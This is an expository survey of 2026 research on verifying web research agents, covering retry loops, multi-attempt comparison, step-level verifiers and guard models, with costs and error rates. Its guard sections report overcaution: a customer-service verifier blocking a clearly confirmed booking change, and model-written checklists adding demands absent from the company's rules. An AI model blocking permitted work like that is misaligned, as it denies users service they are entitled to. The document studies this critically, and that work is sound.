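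A simpler version doesn't need a new writer. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) requires a source marker on each fact in any research note that draws on more than one page, and every marker must point to a page on the note's list. Ordinary code could enforce the second rule.

The weak point is now the extraction step. If the model misreads "by 40 per cent" as "to 40 per cent" when it makes the record, every later sentence will repeat 36,000 with a link that looks correct. The annotators in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) dealt with inherited errors of this kind by comparing each sentence of a report with what the writer had received, such as the plan and the notes of the agents that did the reading. A sentence can be faithful to a note that is itself wrong. Storing the source's exact words beside the number makes such a misreading easier to catch, as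 a fixed output form does.

Wu designed both the writer and the audit. Both treat a report as a set of claims linked to sources, so the audit may suit ClaimWriter better than it suits other writers. A test with someone else's fact-checker would be more convincing.

### What a perfect claim check would still accept

Even if the checker made no mistakes and the agent corrected 36,000 to 54,000, the half of the report about energy policy could still pass, because the checker never compares a sentence with the user's question. Deleting failed claims could even make the balance worse if most of the remaining claims are off topic.

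The check also can't detect omissions, so it finds no error if the report leaves out cheaper gas and the slump in house building. Measuring necessary facts, as ClaimProbe does, covers part of this gap. But it compares the report only with the evidence the agent retrieved, and the heat-pump agent never opened the association's release.

A claim can also pass this check by accurately repeating a bad source. The installer's blog names the subsidy as the only cause, so a report that repeats this and cites the blog is fully supported. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) warns that FACT, a widely used citation score, measures whether a page supports a statement but cannot establish the source's authority or the claim's truth. Catching this error requires evidence outside the cited page. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) includes a judge that searches the web for corroboration of a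 page's central claim, with a warning that fabricated documents often have plausible but forged addresses. This works less well when several websites have copied the same mistake, since the judge may count them as independent confirmation.

Good evidence can also lead to a bad conclusion. In *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked research agents to make 500 decisions about the direction of AI research, with access only to papers published before a cutoff date. Later papers provided the reference answers. Traceability takes three key decisions from each answer and scores from 0 to 1 how well the earlier evidence supports them. Future-target alignment scores how well the answer matches what happened later.

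In one case, an agent running on Qwen3-235B had to rank several research options and scored 0.892 for traceability but 0.200 for alignment. It ranked the evaluation of embodied systems, such as robots, last because the tools were immature, while the reference treated this gap as the most urgent problem. The low alignment score concerns the ranking, since the benchmark measures factual accuracy separately, and an agent can reason well and still be wrong about the future. The case is also extreme, as the same agent averaged 0.580 for traceability and 0.637 for alignment across all tasks.

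Tian and colleagues scored how far answers departed from the reference in scope, causal role, type of action and time horizon. Answers that departed further tended to have lower factual accuracy and alignment, but the relation to traceability was weak or mixed. They then added a check between gathering the evidence and making the decision. For example, an agent that had to name a bottleneck first had to separate observed failures from their underlying causes. Factual accuracy rose by 0.051 and alignment by 0.028 on a 0-to-1 scale, and most of the gain came from the answers that had departed furthest.

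## Sending rejected answers back for another attempt

A system can return a rejected answer to the agent with an explanation and have the agent try again. This helps only if the verifier is better at recognizing wrong answers than the agent is at avoiding them. That can be true even when both run on the same language model, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it.

### When checking is easier than answering

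Suppose a question asks for a baseball player who attended a certain school, played for two named teams and retired in a certain year. An agent may need hundreds of searches to find him, but once it proposes a name, a verifier needs only a page or two to check his career against the clues. Wan and colleagues call this the asymmetry of verification and built DeepVerifier around it.

The advantage shrinks when an answer depends on what the agent did not find. Wan and colleagues give the example of a question about a researcher's earliest publication. A single page can confirm that a paper exists, but confirming that there is no earlier one takes the same search the agent should have done. Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Marco DeepResearch* when they wrote training questions that had to have exactly one answer. One model wrote two or three clues, another searched for a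 different answer that also fitted them, and a third added clues whenever the search succeeded, for up to ten rounds.

The heat-pump question involves both kinds of claim. A verifier can check the 54,000 figure by opening the heating association's release. It can also check that cheaper gas contributed to the fall, but it would have to research the question again to establish that the report covers all the main causes.

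A verifier that repeats the entire task loses the advantage of checking and can make the same mistakes as the agent. For example, if it starts by searching for heat-pump sales, it may open the same installer's blog, misread the percentage and confirm the agent's incorrect answer of 36,000.

### How DeepVerifier checks an answer

DeepVerifier avoids this by asking a few narrow questions about the weakest parts of the agent's work. It proceeds in six steps:

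1. A model summarizes the trajectory, listing the sources the agent visited at each step and the information it took from them. The runs that Wan and colleagues collected averaged 8.2 million tokens, far too many for a model to read at once.
2. The model looks for suspicious behaviour in this summary and matches each instance to an entry in the list of known failures described earlier.
3. It writes the fewest follow-up questions needed to test the answer, with a maximum of three. Each names a source and asks something that the source can settle with a yes or no.
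4. A research agent with web search answers these questions one at a time.
5. A judge reads the summary, the suspected errors and the new findings, then scores the answer from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 4 (entirely correct). The system rejects scores of 1 and 2.
6. If the answer fails, a model writes a short reflection and up to three instructions, and the agent tries again. The loop ends when the judge accepts an answer or the agent reaches the retry limit.

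In the heat-pump case, the summary would show that the agent took its sales figures from an installer. Relying on a secondary source is a known failure, so the model might generate a question about whether the association's release gives third-year sales as 36,000. The research agent would find 54,000 instead, and the judge would probably reject the report. The feedback could then include an instruction to open the release.

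The feedback may also include the correct answer if the verifier has already found it, so some of the improvement can come from the agent copying the verifier's answer.

This procedure is less suited to catching goal drift. A model could notice in the summary that the agent spent ten steps on electricity policy, and the judge can compare those steps with the original task. But the follow-up questions only test what sources say, as a claim check does.

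### What the searches and the narrow questions contribute

Wan and colleagues tested DeepVerifier on answers from GAIA-Web, the part of GAIA that requires web browsing. They also tested one version that could not do its own searches and another that did not split the problem into smaller questions. Both the agent and the verifier ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The study measures how well each version rejects wrong answers. Precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected. The published percentages match a set of 42 wrong and 48 right answers, which gives the counts in the last two columns.

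| Version | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepVerifier | 75.00% | 71.43% | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 |
| Without its own searches | 100.00% | 14.29% | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 |
| Without splitting the problem | 86.96% | 47.62% | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 |

Without searches, the verifier never rejected a right answer, but it caught only obvious problems, such as an agent failing to complete an action. It accepted the other 36 wrong answers because it could not find evidence against them. The version that did not split the problem could search, but it tended to redo the entire task and repeat the agent's reasoning errors.

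The full system found the most wrong answers and had the highest F1, at 73.17% compared with 61.54% without splitting and 25.00% without searches. But it judged 68 of the 90 answers correctly, only three more than the version without splitting, because it caught ten more wrong answers but also rejected seven more right ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what happens when the agent tries again.

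### What happened over ten rounds

On the full GAIA development set, accuracy rose from about 52% to a peak of 60.1% in the fourth round of feedback and was about 59% after ten rounds. The largest gain was 12.22 percentage points on questions that required web browsing, but only 2.64 points on the others. This difference fits the design, since a verifier that checks sources helps less with puzzles and calculations.

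BrowseComp accuracy rose from 5% to 8% after one round and 10% after two, stayed at 10% after the third, then fell to 9%. Accuracy on xBench-DeepSearch rose from 41% to 47% in two rounds, fell back to 41% in the third and finished at 44%.

Wan and colleagues attribute the early peaks to two opposing changes. Many wrong answers become right in the early rounds, but these corrections quickly become rarer. A smaller number of right answers become wrong, but this continues in later rounds. An accepted answer is final, so the system can lose a right answer only if the verifier first rejects it. The drop on xBench-DeepSearch from 47% to 41% means at least 6% of all answers went from right to wrong in a single round.

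Because of these swings, the best round's score can also overstate the gain a developer should expect. Wan and colleagues could identify the best round because they had the answer key, but a developer has to choose the number of rounds in advance. Choosing three for xBench-DeepSearch would have brought no gain.

Further rounds can also make a wrong answer final. DeepVerifier accepted 12 of the 42 wrong answers in the GAIA-Web test, so the loop would never retry them. At that 71% rejection rate, and if each check is independent, an agent that keeps giving wrong answers has a 74% chance of getting one accepted within four checks. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) analyses a similar loop, in which each solution is right or wrong, and either final or still open to revision. It finds that wrong final solutions can dominate when the problem is hard and the model is overconfident in its own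 work.

The results also depend on the underlying model. With GPT-4.1, accuracy on GAIA rose only from 29.5% to 32.5%. Wan and colleagues then trained the small model Qwen3-8B partly on 4,646 examples of verification, drawn from cases where DeepVerifier had reached the right verdict. Ten rounds of feedback raised this model's accuracy by 5.5 points to 32.2%. The same base model gained 2.6 points when trained without those examples and hardly anything without any of this training. A weak model may need to learn how to use feedback before a retry loop helps much.

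### When another attempt stops helping

A simple calculation shows when to stop. Let $P$ be the precision of the verifier's rejections. Let $g$ be the chance that another attempt turns a rejected wrong answer into a right one, and $d$ the chance that it turns a rejected right answer into a wrong one. If the system sends back $N$ answers, the expected change in the number of right answers is

$$\Delta = N\,[P g - (1-P)d].$$

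Another round improves accuracy only while expected repairs exceed expected damage:

$$P g > (1-P)d.$$

The full DeepVerifier rejected 40 answers, 30 wrong and 10 right, so $P$ was 0.75. At that precision, for retries to raise the number of right answers, the chance of repairing a wrong answer must be more than a third of the chance of spoiling a right one. If both chances were 30%, the agent would repair nine answers and spoil three, raising the total from 48 right answers to 54.

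Later rounds repair fewer answers for each one they spoil because the easy repairs are already done. Suppose the verifier still rejects nine wrong answers and three right ones, and the chance of repairing a wrong answer has fallen to 5% while the chance of spoiling a right one is still 30%. On average, the agent would repair 0.45 answers and spoil 0.9, so the developer should have stopped earlier. These percentages are invented, but they produce the same early rise and later decline as the GAIA results.

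The condition leaves out recall because recall affects only how many wrong answers get another attempt. Higher recall increases the benefit of a useful round, but it can't compensate for retries that break more answers than they fix.

The same calculation shows that the verifier with the best F1 is not always best for a retry loop. If $g$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 0.5, the full system repairs 9 answers and spoils 5, for a net gain of 4. The version that does not split the problem repairs 6 and spoils 1.5, for a net gain of 4.5. In a single round, the full system is better only if $g$ is more than 0.7 times $d$.

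A developer can't observe $g$ or $d$ in daily use, because nobody knows which answers are right. The developer has to estimate them on questions with known answers, separately for each round, and with enough questions that a swing like the one on xBench-DeepSearch does not determine the limit. Reducing the damage may be easier. For example, the system could keep every earlier answer and replace one only if the new answer scores clearly higher.

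### Comparing ten attempts at the same task

A system can also have the agent make several attempts from the start and use the differences between them to decide what to check. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten attempts per task. The same model wrote and verified the answers, without access to reference answers or grading rubrics.

Taking the most common answer from several attempts works poorly. The researchers compared individual values in Claude Opus 4.8's answers on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was still wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt had the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

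VeriHarness has two verifiers. The disagreement resolver searches for evidence that would settle claims on which the ten attempts differ. The consensus challenger looks for ways that claims shared by all ten could be wrong, and for requirements that every attempt missed. A fresh copy of the model then reviews both sets of findings, chooses one attempt as a base and lists the corrections that the evidence supports.

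In one of the paper's examples, three attempts to find a company's 2025 revenue all give the currency as US dollars. Two take 100 million from a draft report and the third takes 120 million from the final report, so voting would have chosen 100 million US dollars. The resolver checks the version history and chooses 120 million, and the challenger finds from the source's metadata that the currency should be euros.

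If ten agents researched the heat pumps, seven might report 36,000 and three might report 54,000. The resolver could settle the disagreement by opening the association's release. If all ten left out the slump in house building, only the challenger could notice the omission. Comparing attempts might also expose a detour, since the ten agents probably wouldn't all spend ten steps on the electricity market.

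Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five benchmarks of long office and coding tasks. The scores below are averages over all five.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best attempt according to the grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

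A verifier with the same files and tools, but without the two separate checks or their instructions on what to look for, achieved only about half of the gain from choosing an attempt. Corrections raised both models' scores on every benchmark. They are also less risky than a complete retry, because the system edits only the parts of the draft that the evidence contradicts.

The last row shows that, even after corrections, both models scored at least seven points below what they would have achieved if the best of their ten original attempts had always been chosen.

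Errors that every attempt shares are still hard to catch. On APEX-Agents, the attempts VeriHarness chose scored 6.1 points above the average attempt when the answers differed, but only 0.6 points above when all ten agreed. The challenger did little harm, since it never refuted a claim that was right in all ten attempts. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step. When the researchers let the system learn new checks from its failures, it learned not to count a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the other attempts.

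This method is expensive because it runs ten attempts even when the first is right. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so a set of ten cost about $40 before any verification. With DeepVerifier, the agent tries again only after a rejection, though each retry can be a full run.

### A small model that checks its own answers

Zhu and colleagues trained Marco DeepResearch, a model with 8 billion parameters, to verify results as it works. They had one agent split a question into parts, another research the parts, and a third verify both the partial results and the final answer. If a result failed verification, the agents revised that step and ran it again. The researchers then converted these runs, including the checks and corrections, into training examples for a single agent. They also retried failed runs with feedback from a verifier and kept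 the new attempts that reached the right answer.

Adding the verified multi-agent trajectories to ordinary ones raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 points on four tests. Most of the gain came from GAIA, where accuracy rose by 5.2 points. Accuracy on the two BrowseComp tests rose by less than one point.

Verification during answering had a larger effect. Marco makes up to 600 tool calls per question. If a search fails or reaches its step limit, the system discards everything except the original question and the standing instructions, and the model starts again. Fixed rules and the model itself check each answer it proposes. The model can continue searching and propose other answers, and at the end it compares all the candidates and chooses one.

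| Method | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp sample | Chinese BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 61.2 | 75.0 | 17.3 | 29.3 |
| With fresh starts | 61.5 | 72.0 | 23.7 | 38.9 |
| With fresh starts and verification | 69.9 | 82.0 | 32.3 | 47.1 |

Fresh starts raised scores on both BrowseComp tests, made almost no difference on GAIA, and lowered the score on xBench-DeepSearch. Verification then added between 8.2 and 10.0 points on all four. The same amount of extra searching without verification might have produced part of that gain, because a model that continues after its first answer also searches more, and the limit of 600 calls is generous.

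Marco keeps all its candidate answers, which protects against the damage seen in DeepVerifier's later rounds. If the third answer is right and the fifth is wrong, Marco can still choose the third, though its final comparison can also make mistakes.

With this method, Marco scored 47.1% on Chinese BrowseComp, slightly above the 46.7% published for the 30-billion-parameter Tongyi DeepResearch. On the English version, Marco scored 31.4% and Tongyi DeepResearch 43.4%, so verification did not make up for Marco's smaller size there.

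### Retrying a report

Most of these tests have short answers that a grader can compare with a key. Wan and colleagues suggest that their approach extends naturally to reports, but they didn't test this. The memos and other documents in the VeriHarness benchmarks are closer to research reports, and graders often marked them against rubrics. But the agents in those benchmarks worked mainly from files supplied with the task, whereas a web research agent also has to find its sources and decide which to trust.

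The rule for when to stop retrying changes when an answer contains many claims. Suppose a report has 30 claims, one of them wrong, and that redoing all the research and writing has a 60% chance of correcting the error and a 3% chance of introducing an error into each of the other 29 claims. On average, this would fix 0.6 claims and spoil 0.87, making the report slightly worse. Correcting only the failed claim avoids most of this damage.

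But a local correction can't fix every fault. If half the report is about electricity policy, the agent has to remove that half, and it may need more research to explain the fall in sales properly. It should still keep the sales figures and sources that already passed a check.

The feedback can also cause goal drift. DeepVerifier's prompt tells the model writing the feedback that the agent will follow its instructions strictly. An instruction to investigate the association's sales data could therefore lead to a second report that explains how the association counts heat pumps and leaves out why sales fell. A developer can reduce this risk by sending the original request back with the instructions and checking each new draft against both that request and the objections to the previous draft.

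## What it costs to validate every step

Checking every step would have given the heat-pump agent 40 chances to get back on task, but the developer would have paid for 40 extra model calls, and the user might have had to wait for each one. Checks also sometimes block sound steps and can cut short exploration that looks irrelevant at first. These problems are harder to measure than money and delay because they may show up only as a worse answer.

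### A formula for the money

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, break down the cost for coding agents. At a checked step, the agent proposes several possible actions instead of one, and a verifier chooses which to carry out. The cost of a run is then roughly

$$C \approx (1-z)\big[\,x+y + c\,(n-1)(y+\alpha x) + c\,(x+\beta y)\,\big] + C_{\text{gate}}.$$

The symbols mean the following:

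- $x$ and $y$ are the costs of the agent's input and output over a whole run without checks, so the baseline cost is $x+y$.
- $n$ is the number of candidate actions at a checked step.
- $c$ is the share of steps that the system checks.
- $z$ is the fraction by which checking shortens the run, since a better action can save later steps.
- $\alpha$ is the price of cached input as a fraction of the normal price. Providers charge less for text a model has recently processed, and all candidates at one step start from the same history.
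- $\beta$ is the cost of the verifier's output relative to the agent's.
- $C_{\text{gate}}$ is the cost of deciding which steps to check. It is zero if the system checks them all.

In the square brackets, $x+y$ is the cost of the agent's ordinary work, the term with $n-1$ is the cost of its extra candidates, and the last term is the cost of the verifier.

As an illustration, suppose input costs 0.8 and output 0.2, so that a run without checks costs 1. The agent proposes three candidates at each checked step, cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, and the verifier's output costs as much as the agent's. If the system checks every step and this makes the run 15% shorter, the cost is

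$$0.85\,[\,1 + 2\,(0.2 + 0.1\times0.8) + 1\,] \approx 2.18.$$

The verifier accounts for 0.85 of this and the extra candidates for 0.48. If the system checks only 4% of the steps and the run gets no shorter, the cost before the gate is

$$1 + 0.04\times2\,(0.2 + 0.1\times0.8) + 0.04 \approx 1.06.$$

The gate can change this comparison because it has to look at every step. If a small model reads the full history each time at a twentieth of the agent's price, it adds about 0.05, which nearly doubles the extra cost of selective checking. Selective checking would still cost only about half as much as checking every step.

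Checking every step is unlikely to shorten runs enough to offset the added checks. In this example, the run would have to become 61% shorter to break even, but the largest reductions Zou and colleagues observed when checking every step were 17% for one agent model and 19% for another.

A supervisor that reviews each step without asking for alternatives is cheaper, but not by much. With one candidate and no shortening, the formula gives 2, meaning the cost doubles, because a second model of the same price reads and writes as much as the agent. The formula leaves out search charges and any research the verifier does itself, so a claim check that opens new pages at every step would cost more.

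### Results from selective checking

Zou and colleagues verify steps selectively, using a 4-billion-parameter model they trained to act as both gate and verifier. The model scores the action the agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives and the model chooses among all the candidates.

The training data came from replaying different actions from the same point in a run and recording the result of each. GPT-5.6 then scored the actions using those results. The small model learned to predict both the results and the scores, so it can judge an action before the agent takes it.

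The test used 500 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. These are the main results with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent:

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks | Steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Three full attempts, from which the model picks one | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | – |
| The agent's own model checks every step | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 100% |
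| Untrained small model checks every step | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 100% |
| Trained small model checks selected steps | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 3.43% |

With selective checking, the agent solved about nine more of the 500 tasks than with no checks, and it cost 9% more to run. The ranges overlap, so the improvement is uncertain. Zou and colleagues also chose the gate's threshold for this agent using 202 of the same 500 tasks, which may inflate the result. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they used a fixed threshold that was not tuned for that model. The success rate rose from 72.60% to 74.27% and the cost rose by 13%, with a very small gap between the two success ranges.

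The results from another version of the small verifier are a reason for caution. It checked only 0.45% of steps, or roughly 105 steps in a pass over all 500 tasks, but the agent using it solved about seven more tasks than the agent without checks. For the checks to explain the whole gain, about one in 14 checks would have had to turn a failure into a success. That is possible, but chance probably contributed.

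The evidence about cost is stronger because the differences are much larger, but the published costs exclude the hardware needed to run the small verifier, which reads every proposed action. Self-checking at every step cost 3.35 times the baseline in the main experiment, compared with 2.18 times in the worked example. An earlier pilot with three candidates per step was closer to the example, at 2.16 times. The formula includes only one reading of the history per checked step, so it would underestimate the cost of a verifier that rereads the history for each candidate.

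All of this comes from coding, where a bad edit can break a program and a test can reveal the damage. Most steps in web research only read something. A poor search wastes money and may mislead the agent, but it changes nothing outside the run, so preventing it may be worth less than preventing a bad edit.

### How long the agent waits

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the delay from a small guard model that judges whether each tool call is safe before the agent makes it. On AgentDojo, which tests agents on everyday tasks with planted attacks, each check took about 0.6 seconds. The guard checked an average of 4.22 calls per task, which took 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of total task time.

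A more thorough check takes longer. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested a verifier for customer-service agents in simulated conversations with airline customers. Before the agent changes a booking or issues a compensation certificate, the verifier, a second model, reads the whole conversation and the company's rules. It then either allows the tool call or blocks it with a message about what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation. It doesn't check calls that only look something up.

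Each of the three agents below had a verifier running on the same model:

| Model | Extra cost per task | Median wait for a passed check | Mean task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 1.1 cents (21%) | 7.9 s | 32.4 s → 45.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 cents (7%) | 11.3 s | 38.7 s → 57.7 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7 cents (7%) | 19.2 s | 67.5 s → 112.3 s |

Kang and colleagues give the extra cost as $0.56, $0.80 and $0.35 "per trial", but a trial is one pass over all 50 tasks, so the extra cost per task is about a cent. Time increased by 40% to 66%, much more than cost did. The verifier was cheap to run because it made fewer than two checks per task, but the agent had to wait for each verdict and sometimes continue the conversation after a block.

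Replacing the GPT 5.4 verifier with GPT 5.4-mini cut the median wait from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds and brought the mean task time back to 32.8 seconds, but it also halved the benefit. The agent completed 46% of tasks correctly in all four trials without a verifier, 58% with GPT 5.4 and 52% with GPT 5.4-mini.

These figures give a rough idea of the delay for research agents. The runs that Wan and colleagues collected averaged 33 steps, and the longest had 156. Waiting 0.6 seconds at every step would add about 20 seconds to the average run and a minute and a half to the longest. Waiting 7.9 seconds would add over four minutes to the average run and about 20 minutes to the longest. The real delays could be longer, because a research agent's history contains many web pages and takes longer to process than a short customer-service conversation.

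### How false alarms accumulate

A guard that rarely makes mistakes at a single step can still interrupt most long runs. If it wrongly rejects a sound step with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $T$ checks is

$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

| False alarms per check | Run of 33 steps | Run of 156 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 14% |
| 1% | 28% | 79% |
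| 5% | 82% | over 99% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm below 10% in the longest run, the guard could wrongly reject no more than about 0.07% of sound steps. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. A verifier that applies a wrong interpretation of the question may reject many sound steps in one run and none in the next. Fewer runs would then have a false alarm than the table suggests, but the affected runs would have several.

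An error rate of 1% may also be optimistic. Zheng and colleagues tested their guard on 100 complete runs that people had labelled. They report that it recognized 76% of the 50 safe runs, so it wrongly flagged 12. Half of the safe runs contained an attack that the agent had handled safely, which made them harder to judge than ordinary work.

The effect on completed tasks depended on the benchmark. Attack success is the share of planted attacks that work, while AgentHarm uses a score for harmful behaviour. Lower is better on both measures.

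| Benchmark | Attack success or harm score | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1 → 1.2 | 89.7% → 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2 → 9.3 | 73.3% → 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 → 3.4 | 70.9% → 52.8% |

On average across the first two benchmarks, the guard reduced attack success by 77.3% and task completion by only 2.8 points. This headline result leaves out AgentHarm, where task completion fell by 18.1 points. The guard also tests only for safety, so a harmless search about wind targets would pass even if the user had asked about heat pumps.

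The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. In the selective coding system, a false alarm from the gate only triggers a comparison between candidate actions. The comparison costs some money, but the system can still choose the agent's original action. A guard that blocks the action outright forces the agent to find another way.

A block with a useful explanation falls between these two. In one airline task, the verifier made nine blocks, some of them too strict, and the agent still succeeded in all four trials. In another, a customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the verifier blocked the change because the reply was not the single word "yes". The agent succeeded in only one of four trials of that task, down from all four without the verifier.

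Kang and colleagues connect this kind of error to a checklist that a language model wrote from the company's rules. They compared the two by hand and found that five of the 48 items contained demands that were not in the rules. A checklist for research steps could have the same problem if, for example, it turned a preference for official statistics into a ban on every other source.

### An accurate warning can still do harm

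Even a good failure detector can make an agent worse, because the agent has to respond to the warning. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether a run would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic scored the failing run's step as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or let it stand and added a warning, up to three times per run.

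The researchers tested the intervention on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining several facts, and 30 from GAIA. No version raised average accuracy for any of the three agent models. Even the best version lowered MiniMax-M2.1's accuracy from 64.0% to 38.5% on HotPotQA and from 46.7% to 16.7% on GAIA. The other two models lost between 0 and 4.4 points with their best versions. On GAIA, a loss of 4.4 points is little more than one task per run, so only the MiniMax result is clearly large.

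As with retry rounds, the repairs have to outweigh the damage, which here comes from interrupting unfinished work. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of original successes that it turns into failures. Intervention helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

If half of the runs would fail anyway, intervention has to rescue failing runs at a higher rate than it ruins successful ones.

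Vasudev and colleagues suggest measuring these rates on about 50 tasks before turning the intervention on. In their pilot with a simulated household robot, intervention rescued 12% of failures and spoiled 56% of successes. By the formula, intervention could help only if more than 82% of tasks failed without it. About 89% of them did, and a larger test found a gain of 2.8 points.

The pilot's 56% is uncertain because it appears to rest on only 16 successes, nine of which intervention turned into failures. These counts match the published rates if the pilot made three runs of 50 tasks. A research agent that succeeds about half the time would provide more successes to measure, but 50 tasks would still give only a rough estimate.

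These interventions were crude. The agent was warned that it would likely fail but not told what to do about it, and undoing an action doesn't help if the mistake happened ten steps earlier. More specific advice can help. Shen and colleagues found that their trained steering agent's gains grew when it intervened more often. So the harm depends at least partly on the kind of interruption, and developers have to test the advice as well as the detector.

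### Exploration cut short

Open-ended research often requires an agent to follow a lead before anyone can tell whether it is useful. Zhou and colleagues point out that when several directions are plausible, an agent with a single line of search has to choose one first. A check that approves only steps with an obvious benefit will favour the most familiar direction.

In the heat-pump case, a strict relevance check at every step could have prevented the detour into grid charges, but it could also have kept the agent from finding that cheaper gas was one of the three reasons the association gave for the fall in sales. A search for gas prices seems about as far from the question as a search for grid charges.

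In the coding pilot, Zou and colleagues told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. Success fell from 75.5% to 70.2% with three proposals and to 69.2% with five. Runs with three proposals averaged 30.4 steps, down from 46.4. When a verifier checked the steps but the agent kept its original instructions, success stayed slightly above the baseline.

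The agent's behavior changed most between 10% and 40% of the way through a run, when it normally moves from exploring the code to fixing it. Zou and colleagues conclude that having to produce alternatives disrupted this process. Each result comes from a single run over the 500 tasks, but a loss of more than 25 tasks is larger than the other differences in the pilot. The test can't separate the effect of knowing about the verifier from that of having to propose alternatives.

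A supervisor can leave more room for exploration by judging several steps together instead of each one separately. The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* lets the agent continue while it is finding new documents, even if it has not covered every part of the question. If new documents become rare and parts of the question are still open, the controller redirects the search instead of ending it.

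A developer could let the heat-pump agent take three steps on a side topic, then require it to state how those steps helped explain sales. The search for gas prices would probably pass this test, since they affect the cost of running gas heating, the main competitor to heat pumps. The agent would find it harder to justify continuing with wind targets.

### Ways to spend less

It makes sense to check where a mistake would do the most damage. In the coding pilot, checking only the closing phase of each run covered 4% of steps and solved 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the baseline cost. Checking every fifth step covered 21% of steps and solved 75.0% of tasks at 1.39 times the baseline cost. These are also single runs, and the 1.29 figure excludes the cost of the model that identified the closing phase. Still, there is no sign that spreading checks evenly over a run is worth the money.

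The airline verifier saves money by checking only calls that change something. The same rule would skip almost every call a research agent makes, because searches and page visits change nothing outside the run. The closest equivalents are the points where an error becomes harder to undo, such as when the agent records a figure in its notes, moves to a new subgoal or starts the report. The note with 36,000 units could have been checked against the installer's sentence before the agent spent any steps explaining a collapse that never happened.

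**A small gate can control when a research agent verifies its work.** *RIVO* (Li, Huang and Yu, 2026) presents one that estimates how confident the agent is in its current answer, and whether the agent's attention has settled or is moving away from newly found evidence. Simple thresholds on these signals determine whether the agent stops, verifies, redirects the search or continues. If the decision is to continue, a model with 0.6 billion parameters checks it and can redirect the search instead.

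The complete system beat strong alternatives by up to 4.36 points. Removing the small model lowered the success rate by 5.67 points on BrowseCore, a dataset Li and colleagues built themselves. The signals require access to the agent model's internal calculations, which commercial providers generally don't offer. Confidence in a single answer is also a poor guide to whether a long report covers all the causes of a change.

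A small gate can also call a stronger verifier. In a test on 202 of the coding tasks, an agent with a trained gate solved 71.95% when the gate also chose the action and 73.27% when MiniMax-M2.7 chose it, at 1.24 and 1.29 times the baseline cost. The ranges overlap widely. Without checks, the agent solved 68.48%, and using the gate's small model at every step lowered this to 67.16%.

The verifier can catch only the harmful steps that the gate flags. If the gate flags 60% of them and the verifier recognizes 70% of those, the system catches 42%. But fewer checks also mean fewer false alarms. Checking 4% of the steps in a 156-step run, instead of all of them, would cut the chance of at least one false alarm from 79% to about 6%, assuming the same 1% error rate. The actual error rate may be higher, because a gate picks out the steps that are hardest to judge.

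**Running checks in parallel** saves waiting time but not money, as with guardrails on the request. If a check takes 2.6 seconds and the next search takes longer, the user need not notice any delay. Parallel checks suit notes less well than searches, because the agent may already have used a wrong figure by the time the check rejects it. The system therefore needs to keep an earlier state it can return to.

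**Checking several steps together** lets the verifier read the history once for the whole group. With the prices in the worked example and no alternative actions, reviewing each step separately costs about 2 times the baseline, while reviewing them in groups of five costs about 1.36 times. However, the agent can continue for up to four more steps after a mistake before the verifier checks it, and accuracy may suffer, as it often did when judges marked several rubric criteria in one call. Every step is still reviewed, unlike when the verifier checks only every fifth step.

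### Measurements on web research agents

Few studies have directly measured how checking affects the speed, token use or accuracy of web research agents, and those that have cover different parts of the problem. The delay reported for DeepResearchGuard comes from guards that act only between stages and on individual sources, and SupervisorAgent's token count reflects reviews of only the steps its filter selects. Vasudev and colleagues measured how many answers interventions rescued or spoiled, but their research tasks had short answers and a limit of 15 actions. For long, open-ended reports, estimates of the burden of checking every step are still mostly extrapolated from coding and customer service.

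A developer can get better figures from a pilot with the actual agent. The pilot should run the same questions with and without checks, preferably several times because results vary between runs, and record the total cost, the waiting time and how many reports improved or got worse. People should grade at least some of the reports without knowing which runs were checked. Some questions should have answers that depend on a lead that is easy to miss, such as the effect of gas prices on heat-pump sales, because otherwise the pilot will not measure how much useful exploration the checks prevent.

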